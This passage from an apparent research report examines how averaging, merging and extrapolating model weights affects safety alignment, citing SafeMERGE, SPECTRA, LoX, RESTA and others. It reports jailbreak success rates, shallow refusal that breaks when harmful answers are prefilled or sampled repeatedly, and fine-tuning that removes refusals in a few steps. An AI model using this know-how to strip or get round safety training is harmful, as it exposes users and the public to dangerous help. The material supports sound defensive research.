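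Tasks as different as RLHF and translation both need good representations of words, which the early layers of a network supply. Lin and colleagues therefore expected averaging to help most in the early layers. They divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two with their RLHF weights. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the other skills under all three RLHF algorithms they tried.

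Heterogeneous model averaging builds on this by giving each block its own share while holding the mean share fixed. It takes about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model and chooses the shares that make the merged model most likely to produce them. Three blocks worked better than six or nine, which raised reward but lowered reading comprehension. On Zephyr-7B-β, a publicly released aligned model, the method raised the win rate in a chat test judged by GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32% and improved reading comprehension and translation by about a point each.

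This is good evidence that averaging can preserve the qualities people prefer in an answer. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because the reward covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and a merged model could get the same average reward while refusing fewer harmful requests.

Developers have since built averaging into alignment training. WARP, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, trains several copies of a model with RLHF, merges them by SLERP and interpolates the result back toward the model they started from. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 lists an improved version of WARP among its training methods. An aligned model may therefore already be a product of averaging when it is released, and this may be true of the aligned Gemma 3 models that Hu and colleagues interpolated with their pretrained versions. But WARP's designers judged it by how much reward it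 gained for a given distance from the starting model, so its adoption provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

### Averaging only the layers that drifted

If layers respond differently to averaging, a repair might leave most of the downstream model alone. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, pick out the layers where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety and average only those. For each layer they:

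1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's, V = W_aligned − W_pretrained, and take the difference as the direction of safety training.
2. Map the fine-tuning update ΔW onto that direction with C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V.
3. Compute the cosine similarity ρ between ΔW and C·ΔW, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
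4. If ρ falls below a threshold τ, average the layer with the matching layer of a safe model. Otherwise, leave it as it is.

Suppose that V is (1, 0) and τ is 0.7. C maps an update of (4, 3) to (4, 0), which gives ρ = 0.8. This is above τ, so the layer is left unchanged. An update of (3, 4) maps to (3, 0), which gives ρ = 0.6, so the layer is averaged. In a real layer, V is a large matrix, and C favors the directions that alignment training changed most. Some of those changes taught the model to follow instructions and have nothing to do with safety, so V is a rough guide to safety.

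The cosine test uses the direction of an update and ignores its size. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by distance instead, Llama-3.1's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 78.2% to 42.1%. With the cosine test, it reached 78.5%. The test selected 28 or 29 of the 64 adapter layers in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Averaging as few as eight layers removed much of the harm.

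They also tested plain averaging with the aligned model, as Farn and colleagues had proposed. The table shows the results, in percentages, after fine-tuning on school mathematics. They measured harmful answers on a list of requests called DirectHarm.

| Model | Measure | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Plain averaging | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 22.7 | 27.4 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
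| | Harmful answers | 5.0 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| | Harmful answers | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | Mathematics | 58.4 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 72.9 |
| | Harmful answers | 18.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics | 54.6 | 77.0 | 65.7 | 78.4 |
| | Harmful answers | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 |

A second group confirmed that plain averaging repairs much of the damage. SafeMERGE did better, partly because it selects which layers to merge and partly because of the safe model it uses. Djuhera and colleagues made that model by fine-tuning the aligned model on up to 2,500 extra safety examples and keeping whichever version gave the fewest harmful answers. That explains how three of the four repaired models came out safer than the aligned models they started from. Isolating the value of choosing layers requires comparing SafeMERGE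 with averaging every layer with the same safe model. Their threshold experiments do this, since raising τ merges more layers. As τ rose, safety kept improving but mathematics got worse, so selection mainly protects the new skill.

The paper's formula for plain averaging adds half of the aligned model to the whole of the fine-tuned one, so the shares sum to 1.5. A model with its inherited weights scaled up by half would probably not work at all, but these models score normally on general knowledge, so the actual computation was presumably a proper average. Djuhera and colleagues used a single coefficient of 0.5, while Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each task. This difference may partly explain why plain averaging lowered Qwen-2.5's mathematics score by more than 11 points here but did not lower the same model's reasoning score in the earlier study.

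### Adding the alignment vector to a specialist

Some specialist models have no safety training to restore, because their developers trained them directly from a pretrained model. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, took two such models, for medicine and finance, both built on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. The aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct is their sibling, which makes this set-up (c). Their method, MergeAlign, computes one task vector for the specialist and one for the aligned model and adds both to the pretrained weights:

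θ_pretrained + τ_domain + τ_alignment = θ_domain + θ_aligned − θ_pretrained

MergeAlign adds both vectors to the pretrained model without scaling them down, which gives the pretrained weights a coefficient of −1, so the result is not an average. If a weight is 0.40 in the pretrained model, 0.50 in the specialist and 0.60 in the aligned model, MergeAlign sets it to 0.70, while averaging the specialist and aligned models would give 0.55.

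The medical model became almost as safe as the aligned one, giving safe answers to 99.67% of 3,021 test prompts, and it kept nearly all of its medical skill. Thakkar and colleagues also tried making the medical model safer by training it on human preferences. When they updated all its weights this way, it gave safe answers to only 89.55% of the prompts and had a lower medical score (58.58, against 61.33 for MergeAlign).

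Thakkar and colleagues also compared MergeAlign with SLERP between the two siblings. SLERP preserved domain knowledge equally well but scored about 10% lower on safety. They suggest that interpolating all the parameters causes interference between the models. A simpler explanation is that MergeAlign keeps the whole alignment vector, while an even blend keeps roughly half of it. If so, their best result supports adding alignment back in full, and the comparison with SLERP shows that averaging dilutes it.

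MergeAlign also made a Qwen programming model safer with little loss of programming ability. With the mathematics model Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, however, both safety and mathematical skill declined, and randomly deleting half of each task vector's changes with DARE didn't fix the problem. Thakkar and colleagues think mathematical reasoning may be especially sensitive to changes in the weights. The distance between the merged models may also matter. Farn and colleagues merged models a few hundred training steps apart, while independently developed specialists can be much further from their aligned counterparts.

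### Writing the refusal direction back into the weights

The most targeted repair strengthens refusal directly, without averaging. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and earlier interpretability work found that refusal corresponds largely to one direction in them. Removing that direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a method that measures the direction in the aligned model and strengthens it in the downstream model's weights.

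To find the direction r, they average the aligned model's activations over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. They do this at many layers and positions and keep the candidate that controls refusal best. Next they run harmful prompts through the downstream model, and at the chosen layer they identify the main directions in which a weight matrix W responds. Write Π for the operation that keeps those directions and discards the rest. The new matrix is

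W′ = W + α·r·rᵀ·Π·W

where α sets the strength. For an input x, the old output is h = Wx and the new one is

h′ = h + α·(rᵀΠh)·r

The quantity in brackets is the amount of refusal signal already in the part of the output that Π keeps. With α = 0.1, a harmful prompt with a signal of 5 gets an extra 0.5, while a harmless prompt with a signal of 0.2 gets only 0.02. Because SPECTRA amplifies existing signal, it depends on the downstream model still producing some refusal signal for harmful requests.

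The medical version of Llama-2 still produced one, at about three quarters of its former strength. Chhabra and colleagues traced almost none of the loss to the weights of the layer where they measured it. Earlier layers were passing that layer different inputs, so restoring only its old weights would have achieved little. Methods that repair layers one by one may have the same problem.

They applied SPECTRA to five publicly available downstream models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, before and after applying SPECTRA, on plain requests, under three jailbreak methods, and on harmful requests specific to each model's domain. GPTFuzz mutates known jailbreak templates, and TAP uses a language model to search through branching sets of rewordings.

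| Downstream model | Plain | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 | 17 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.45 → 7.05 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7 | 36 → 0 | 20 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

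The gains on Gemma-2 are very large, but GCG still succeeded more than 40% of the time on the legal and financial Llama models. Chhabra and colleagues tuned α separately for each model and estimated the refusal direction partly from AdvBench, which also supplied the plain test requests. The method might therefore do less well on a new model and test set. The results in medicine, law and finance are the most encouraging for novel inputs, because the method used no harmful requests written for those domains.

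No one has directly compared SPECTRA with plain averaging, but Chhabra and colleagues compared SPECTRA with SafeMERGE on false refusals, using 1,000 ordinary harmless instructions. SafeMERGE raised the share that the models refused by 11 to 19 percentage points, while SPECTRA raised it by at most 1.3. SafeMERGE's increase is large, though the result comes from the designers of a rival method. The general tests of knowledge and instruction-following that Djuhera and colleagues used had not revealed the increase. Farn and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal either, so some of the safety that plain averaging restored could also have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

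### From plain requests to disguised ones

The main objection to Farn and colleagues' result is that it covers only plain harmful requests, as does SafeMERGE's. The "before" figures in the last table show how much such a test can miss. All three downstream Llama-2 models refused all 100 plain requests, yet GCG attacks succeeded against them 31% to 66% of the time. Some of that weakness may have been present in the aligned original, but a developer who had tested only plain requests would have concluded that nothing needed repair.

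The toy scores from the image comparison show how averaging could restore one kind of refusal and not the other. As before, a positive score means refusal, but the aligned model is now the earlier one. Let it score +4 on a plain harmful request and +0.5 on a disguised one, and let the downstream model score −1 on both:

Plain: 4(1 − λ) − λ = 4 − 5λ, which is positive when λ < 0.8

Disguised: 0.5(1 − λ) − λ = 0.5 − 1.5λ, which is positive when λ < 1/3

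At λ = 0.5 the merged model refuses the plain request and complies with the disguised one. A λ chosen for medical skill could easily fall between the two thresholds. Lowering λ below 1/3 would restore both refusals but lose some of what the model learned in fine-tuning. But a jailbreak that already works on the aligned model scores below zero for both the aligned and the fine-tuned model, so in this simple picture no λ in between makes the merged model refuse it.

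## The view that averaging toward the pretrained model weakens aligned behavior

When the earlier model is the pretrained one, as in set-up (a), lowering λ weakens alignment. In task-vector form the merged model is θ_pretrained + λτ, so a λ of 0.9 shrinks every weight change from alignment training by a tenth, and a λ of 0.5 halves it. Developers still have a reason to lower λ, because alignment training also makes models overconfident and their answers less varied, but doing so may remove refusals before it removes the overconfidence.

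### Why refusal might go first

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining has settled most of what it can do, and this later training may change the model only superficially. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer (a token is a word or part of one), which they call shallow alignment. On the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and an aligned Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

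They then took the pretrained versions of the two models, began each answer with the opening words of a refusal, and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Pretrained model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

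The aligned versions scored 0 and 2.1 without any supplied opening. A five-word opening therefore made a model with no safety training about as safe as one that had it. Pretraining text presumably contains many refusals, and a text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can succeed by teaching only the opening.

A second experiment looked for this shortcut in the aligned models. Qi and colleagues paired each request with a complete harmful answer and compared the aligned and pretrained models' predictions at every token. Their measure was the KL divergence, which for predictions p and q is

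D(p‖q) = Σ p(t)·log[p(t)/q(t)]

summed over all possible next tokens t. It is zero when the two models predict the same thing. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, then, the aligned model continues it much as the pretrained model would. When Qi and colleagues supplied more and more of a harmful answer, the aligned models' attack success rate climbed from near zero to over 50%.

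The training procedure explains why alignment is shallow. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then break off to refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so the reward seldom penalizes one. More than two years later, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned.

None of these experiments averages weights, so applying their results to merging is an inference. Suppose the aligned model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and the pretrained model 5% of the time, and that merging averages the log-odds of the two (as it would if training had changed only the last layer). The merged model then opens with a refusal 98% of the time at λ = 0.9 and about 70% at λ = 0.5. But a user can ask more than once. Over ten tries, the chance that at least one answer doesn't open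 with a refusal is about 10% for the aligned model, 19% at λ = 0.9 and 97% at λ = 0.5. Qi and colleagues list repeated sampling among the attacks that shallow alignment helps to explain. If the aligned model only just refuses a request, less averaging toward the pretrained model would be enough to stop the refusal, as in the toy scores for disguised requests.

The shallowness of safety training also gives the merged model some protection. If a refusal opening is nearly all that a model needs in order to refuse, averaging has to preserve only that opening. Safety training also changed the predictions for the first tokens most, which is why divergence is high there. Refusals of plain harmful requests could therefore survive a good deal of averaging.

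Fine-tuning can remove refusal while moving the weights very little. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six. But those steps moved the weights in the direction that most quickly produces harmful answers. Averaging moves them toward the pretrained model, and moving the same distance in that direction could do far less damage.

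### What averaging buys

Hu and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of set-up (a). They tested λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and later added Llama-3.1-8B to the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models. Most of their results come from SLERP, but the straight average gave almost the same numbers. For Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0.5, the two methods' accuracy differed by 0.03 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

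Their main interest was calibration. To compute the expected calibration error, a tester sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n)·|accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and n the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and 400 with 60% confidence, and half of each group is right. The error is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28.

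The table shows their results on MMLU-Pro, with accuracy in percent.

| Model | Accuracy: pretrained | λ = 0.5 | Aligned | Calibration error: pretrained | λ = 0.5 | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 44.1 | 39.8 | 0.024 | 0.265 | 0.533 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 51.9 | 47.8 | 0.037 | 0.219 | 0.478 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 | 36.5 | 37.7 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.191 |

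For three of the four models, the averaged model was more accurate than both the pretrained and aligned models, as in the main CLIP experiment, and had at most about half the aligned model's calibration error. If the aligned Gemma-3-12B was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93% (39.8% accuracy plus 53.3 percentage points of calibration error). At λ = 0.5, the same calculation gives about 71%.

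The benefits grew with model size. The best merge beat the aligned model by more than 4 points for the two largest Gemmas and by much less for the small ones. Merging also helped on open-ended tasks. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers groups of people give, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pretrained model and 18.2 for the aligned one. Hu and colleagues conclude that λ = 0.5 is a good default across their benchmarks.

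Averaging toward the pretrained model is a poor default for a chatbot. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required word. Gemma-3-12B scored 77.1 when aligned and 47.5 at λ = 0.5, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.8% to 43.0%. Averaging therefore weakens some of what alignment training taught, by an amount that depends heavily on the skill.

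### What it appears to cost

Hu and colleagues ran two safety tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. ToxiGen concerns hateful statements about minority groups, and a higher score is safer. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for building weapons or attacking computer systems, and a lower score is safer. The table shows both scores alongside instruction-following scores.

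| λ | Gemma: ToxiGen | IFEval | WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | IFEval | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 29.4 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 51.4 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 67.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 56.8 | 62.1 |
| 1 (aligned) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 71.4 | 58.4 |

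Alignment training raised Gemma's ToxiGen score by 43.2 points. The share of that gain lost at λ = 0.9 is

(86.4 − 58.2) / (86.4 − 43.2) = 28.2 / 43.2 = 65%

The same calculation for IFEval gives 0.9 / 57.7, or less than 2%. Giving the pretrained model a tenth of the mixture apparently removed two thirds of Gemma's safety gain and almost none of its ability to follow instructions. Qwen lost 35% of its IFEval gain and all of its ToxiGen gain, ending 2.2 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen.

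Taken at face value, these numbers are the best evidence for dilution. If they are right, dilution would also be dangerous, because a developer who checked only whether the merged Gemma still followed instructions would not notice it.

### Whether the ToxiGen drop is real

Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of "generative toxicity", which suggests that the model writes text and a judge checks it for hate. The data allow two kinds of test, and *Eureka* (2024), a Microsoft evaluation report, uses both. In one, the model labels statements as toxic or neutral, and its score is the percentage it labels correctly. In the other, the model continues a statement, and a second model rates the result for toxicity from 1 to 5.

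Hu and colleagues' *ToxiGen* scores almost certainly measure classification. They say they ran all their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, a software package whose README describes the *ToxiGen* task as "Classify input text as either hateful or not hateful". Their scores are also percentages, and the aligned Gemma's 86.4 is close to the 86.1% accuracy that *Eureka* reports for GPT-4o. The original paper, *ToxiGen* (2022), supplies a test set with human-checked labels for this purpose. How well a model labels hateful statements doesn't determine whether it would write them on request.

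Gemma scored exactly 43.2 at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and 43.3 at 0.4 and 0.5. Because the test is classification, such uniform scores suggest that these models gave the same answer to nearly every statement, and that this answer was correct for about 43.2% of them. A model that always gave the opposite answer would score about 56.8. Gemma at λ = 0.8 and 0.9, and Qwen at every λ below 1, scored between 57.8 and 60.3. If so, only the two aligned models did much better than a model could by giving the same answer every time.

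Gemma's general abilities barely changed between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1, so it would be surprising if the model completely lost one ability over that range. A shift in preference between the two labels could produce the same scores. If the merged model still gives hateful statements a higher probability of "hateful" than neutral ones, but now leans toward "not hateful" on all of them, its accuracy collapses even though it can still tell them apart. Checking how well the model ranks the statements by their probability of "hateful", instead of which label it prefers, would detect this.

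Prompt format is another possible cause. Developers train aligned models on conversations with special markers around each turn, and these models can behave differently when a question arrives without the markers. If Hu and colleagues' tests used the markers for the aligned model and omitted them for the merges, the format would have changed at exactly the point where the scores jump. Their description of the set-up doesn't settle which models received them, but three patterns in their other results point this way:

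- Gemma's calibration error on MMLU-Pro rises by 0.035 from λ = 0.8 to 0.9, by 0.103 from 0.9 to 1 and by only 0.015 from 1 to 1.1. A smooth curve on both sides of a single jump looks more like a change in the test than a change in the model.
- Llama-3.1-8B answered 37.7% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly both at λ = 0.9 and when aligned, yet its calibration error was 0.064 in the first case and 0.191 in the second. Its IFEval score was 39.2 and 73.0.
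- At λ = 0.6, two merges of Qwen2.5-7B, one by SLERP and one by straight averaging, were within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU-Pro and on a set of reasoning tasks. On IFEval they scored 53.4 and 32.7. Something other than the weights probably caused that gap.

Gemma's IFEval score hardly changed between 0.9 and 1, which counts against this explanation. For the explanation to hold, the format would have to affect how well the model labels statements but not how well it follows instructions. This is possible, since a model that has seen many instructions may recognize one without the markers. Rerunning ToxiGen on all the models in one format would take little effort and would show how much of the drop remains.

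The remaining gap, and the largest for this report, is that Hu and colleagues report no test of refusal, on either plain requests or jailbreaks. Their data show that a modest amount of averaging may make a model worse at labeling hate speech, but they don't establish how the model responds when someone asks it for help with a crime.

### The pretrained model as a safety floor

Hu and colleagues urge developers to test any merged model thoroughly, but argue that the harm from weakened guardrails has a limit. The pretrained model is already public, so anyone who wants a model without safety training can download it. They call this the "Safety Floor" and say any merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model alone.

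Their own scores don't quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the pretrained Qwen on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On WMDP, where higher is worse, all nine Gemma merges scored above both the pretrained and the aligned model, and so did the six Qwen merges from λ = 0.4 to 0.9. The ToxiGen differences may be noise, since those models gave one answer to almost every question. The WMDP result is more likely to be a real effect, because merging raised accuracy on general knowledge above both originals, and nothing in the method would limit that improvement to harmless subjects. The WMDP increases are small, though, at most 2.6 points over the pretrained Gemma and 1.7 over the pretrained Qwen.

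A more basic problem with comparing a merge to its pretrained parent is that the two differ in capability. The pretrained Gemma scored 19.4 on IFEval, and the merge at λ = 0.9 scored 76.2. If the merge had lost its refusals, it would be a much more capable assistant for someone with bad intentions than the pretrained model, even if their safety scores were identical. Hu and colleagues could answer that such a person has other options, since anyone who can merge the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away. Qi and colleagues' result with six training steps supports this answer.

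That answer works for whether publishing a merge adds to the dangers of open models. It doesn't apply to a company that replaces its aligned chatbot with a merge to improve calibration. Its users never had access to the pretrained model, so the merge should be compared with the chatbot they were using before.

### Moving past the aligned model

If shrinking the alignment update weakens aligned behavior, enlarging it should strengthen that behavior, at least up to a point. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. They first averaged the weights of models from before and after preference training, the stage that teaches a model which of two answers people like better. The averaged models usually earned a reward between those of the two originals. (Lin and colleagues had found that mild averaging of this kind did not lower reward, but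 that more of it did.) Because the averages usually scored below the preference-trained model, Zheng and colleagues reasoned that moving the weights past that model, in the same direction, might raise the reward further.

Their method, ExPO, computes

θ_new = θ_after + α·(θ_after − θ_before)

which is interpolation with λ = 1 + α. Here θ_before is a model that has already had instruction training, so ExPO extends only the last stage of alignment. They tried α from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the value with the highest reward on a development set.

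ExPO improved all 12 public models tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. After a correction for answer length, the largest gain was from 21.2% to 25.7% of comparisons won, and the smallest was 0.3 points. In a controlled experiment, ExPO raised the win rate of a model trained on only 20% of the preference data from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of a model trained on all of it.

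Extending an update also amplifies its faults. The people or models who ranked the training answers tended to favor longer ones, and some of the models in these experiments had learned to write longer answers as a shortcut. For those models, even a small α made answers much longer without making them much better. AlpacaEval measures whether a judge prefers an answer, so these results provide little evidence about refusal.

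Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tested safety directly. They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 65,600 examples of preferred and rejected answers until it refused plain harmful requests, and then asked how well the refusals would survive later fine-tuning. LoX strengthens only the main directions of the alignment update. Any matrix of changes ΔW is a sum of simple patterns, which a standard calculation (singular value decomposition) sorts from strongest to weakest. If Proj_k(ΔW) is the part of the update that lies along the k strongest, then

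W_new = W_pretrained + ΔW + α·Proj_k(ΔW)

The choice of k was based on how few patterns could reproduce the effect of safety training on their own. Adding only the top six to the pretrained weights brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to about zero, so in this model refusal of plain requests depended on a small part of the update. Uniform averaging shrinks that part along with the rest of the update.

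With k = 6 and α = 1.25, they fine-tuned the model on five datasets and gave it 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Later fine-tuning | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11 | 0 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52 | 7 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32 | 9 |
| 10 examples teaching absolute obedience | 84.3 | 42.3 |
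| 100 harmful examples | 63 | 9 |

The reductions range from 11 to 54 points. Before the later fine-tuning, the ASR was about zero with or without LoX, so a test of plain requests would not have shown the improvement or the differences in how much safety training the models had received. For a version aligned on only 22,500 examples, the ASR was also zero before mathematics training but between 33% and 53% afterward (the paper gives three different figures). This supports the idea that two models can refuse the same requests but differ greatly in how well their refusals hold up under later fine-tuning.

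LoX is less dependable than the table suggests. The 42.3% for obedience training is the mean of three runs that came out at 12%, 38% and 77%. On the version aligned with fewer examples, LoX raised the ASR of the same attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. On the main model, a smaller extension (α = 0.5) was also worse than none, with an ASR of 97.6% after obedience training, compared with 84.3% without LoX. Aligned behavior therefore doesn't simply grow in proportion to the update.

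Extending the model also lowered its helpfulness score, from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale before any further fine-tuning. When asked to teach people how to commit identity theft, the extended model replied "No such thing." At α = 1.5 its answers became nonsense. Some of the added safety may come from the model becoming curt in general. A test of over-refusal would help to check this.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, look for a purer safety direction. The difference between an aligned and a pretrained model mixes refusal with helpfulness, so extending it strengthens both. Their method, RESTA, instead makes a deliberately unsafe copy of the aligned model by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Subtracting the unsafe copy from the aligned model leaves a vector δ that should mostly represent safety. To repair a downstream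 model, they add half of it:

θ_repaired = θ_downstream + 0.5·δ

If fine-tuning on some task subtracted 0.3δ as a side effect, RESTA's repair, which adds 0.5δ, would leave the model 0.2δ beyond its original position in the safety direction. If fine-tuning subtracted 0.8δ, the model would still be 0.3δ short after the repair. RESTA can thus restore lost safety or add to it, depending on how much fine-tuning removed.

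Researchers tested RESTA on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on instructions in Chinese, English and Hindi, and on code and mathematics. Averaged over these tasks and three existing sets of harmful questions, RESTA reduced the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% when fine-tuning used LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% when it changed all the weights.

RESTA also helped in languages that its 100 harmful examples did not include. It cut the LoRA models' rate of harmful answers by 26 points on Vietnamese translations of the paper's own set of 550 questions, and by 17 points on Chinese translations. This is one of the few results that bear on a natural shift, but the 100 examples came from the English version of the same set, so up to a fifth of the translated questions had originals that were used to build δ.

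### Whether size explains the collapse

Hu and colleagues got a very different result when they extended Gemma-3-12B beyond its aligned version.

| λ | IFEval | Hard mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 39.8 |
| 1.1 | 75.4 | 55.1 | 38.4 |
| 1.2 | 71.4 | 52.8 | 36.7 |
| 1.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 29.5 |
| 2.0 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 11.6 |

ExPO used the same range of λ, from 1.1 to 1.5, and its models improved. An obvious difference is the size of the update. Hu and colleagues extended the full difference between Google's released model and its pretrained version. ExPO extends one stage of preference training, which usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so the update is small, and even λ = 1.5 adds only half as much again.

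A rough calculation shows why the length of the update could matter. Let d be that length, so that the extension moves the weights a distance αd. If the behavior being trained is still improving at the aligned model, a short extension improves it roughly in proportion to αd. Other skills are already near their best, where the loss is nearly flat, so a small move does them little harm, but the harm can grow with (αd)². The gain therefore outweighs the harm when the extension is short but not when it is long. The argument resembles a standard bound that Song and Zheng give for averaging two trained models, in which the worst-case rise in loss at the midpoint grows with the square of the distance between them. If Gemma's update were ten times as long as a typical ExPO update, the same α could do up to a hundred times the damage.

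Several of the results fit this account. In ExPO's controlled experiments, the model trained on 20% of the data gained more from extension than the one trained on all of it, and training with larger steps or for longer reduced the gain. RESTA's vector comes from only 100 examples, so it is probably short. LoX also seems to fit, although α = 1.25 more than doubles the alignment update in the chosen directions. The ten strongest directions account for only about 39% of the update's length, so extending the top six by 1.25 adds at most 1.25 × 0.39 ≈ 0.48 of the original length, about the same as ExPO at its upper limit. When Perin and colleagues extended the whole update by 1.25, the model's output broke down.

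The direction of the update matters as well as its size. The ExPO model trained on 5% of the data presumably had the shortest update, yet it gained less than the 20% model, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that so little data had not pointed the update in the right direction. They also extended the step from a pretrained Mistral model to its instruction-trained version, which is closer to what Hu and colleagues did, and performance fell. They explain that instruction training doesn't aim at human preferences, so going further in that direction shouldn't be expected to produce responses people prefer. But instruction training may also move the weights further than preference training does, so this experiment can't separate the effect of direction from that of size. LoX at least shows that extending an update that starts from a pretrained model can work.

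To separate the effect of an update's size from that of its direction, researchers would need to extend several updates by the same absolute distance and measure refusal along the way. Hu and colleagues' tests above λ = 1 cover reasoning, knowledge, instruction-following and calibration, but not safety. In a safety test, Gemma at λ = 2.0 might have given almost no harmful answers because it got only 0.6% of hard mathematics problems right and may have been unable to explain how to do anything dangerous.

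## The view that the other model decides the outcome

The first two views describe how a behavior changes with λ. On a third view, the other model in the average matters more than λ, because a behavior persists to the extent that the other model already has it. This view best fits set-up (c), the merging of sibling fine-tunes.

Suppose two fine-tunes have changed the weights of a model θ₀ by c + m and c + f, where c is a change they have in common and m and f are peculiar to each. Their even average is

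θ₀ + ½(c + m) + ½(c + f) = θ₀ + c + ½m + ½f

Evenly averaging the two models keeps the change they share, c, at full strength and halves the changes found in only one of them. If c produces some behavior, the merged model should keep that behavior at any mixing coefficient. If only one model has c, the even average contains half of it, but half of a change doesn't necessarily produce half of the behavior.

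Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested this idea by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, three times, each time on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were the same in every run. They then scored how well each model had memorized its articles, on a scale where the original GPT-2 scores 1 and a lower score means more memorization. Each fine-tuned model scored 0.22 on its own articles. A model made by averaging the weights of all three scored 0.24 on the shared articles and about 0.66 on articles used to train only one of them. By this measure, the averaged model kept nearly all of the memorization of shared articles and a little under half of the memorization of unshared ones.

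They also trained six copies of BERT, an older text classifier, to use different false shortcuts when classifying film reviews, such as the order of two inserted marker words. Averaging the weights of all six reduced the use of these shortcuts to about chance, and the merged model classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the models it was made from. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes the same method to counter behavior that an attacker has hidden in a model.

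We can learn little about behavior on novel inputs from memorized articles and marker words. To study it, we need a behavior that fine-tuning never taught directly but that appears on unrelated prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

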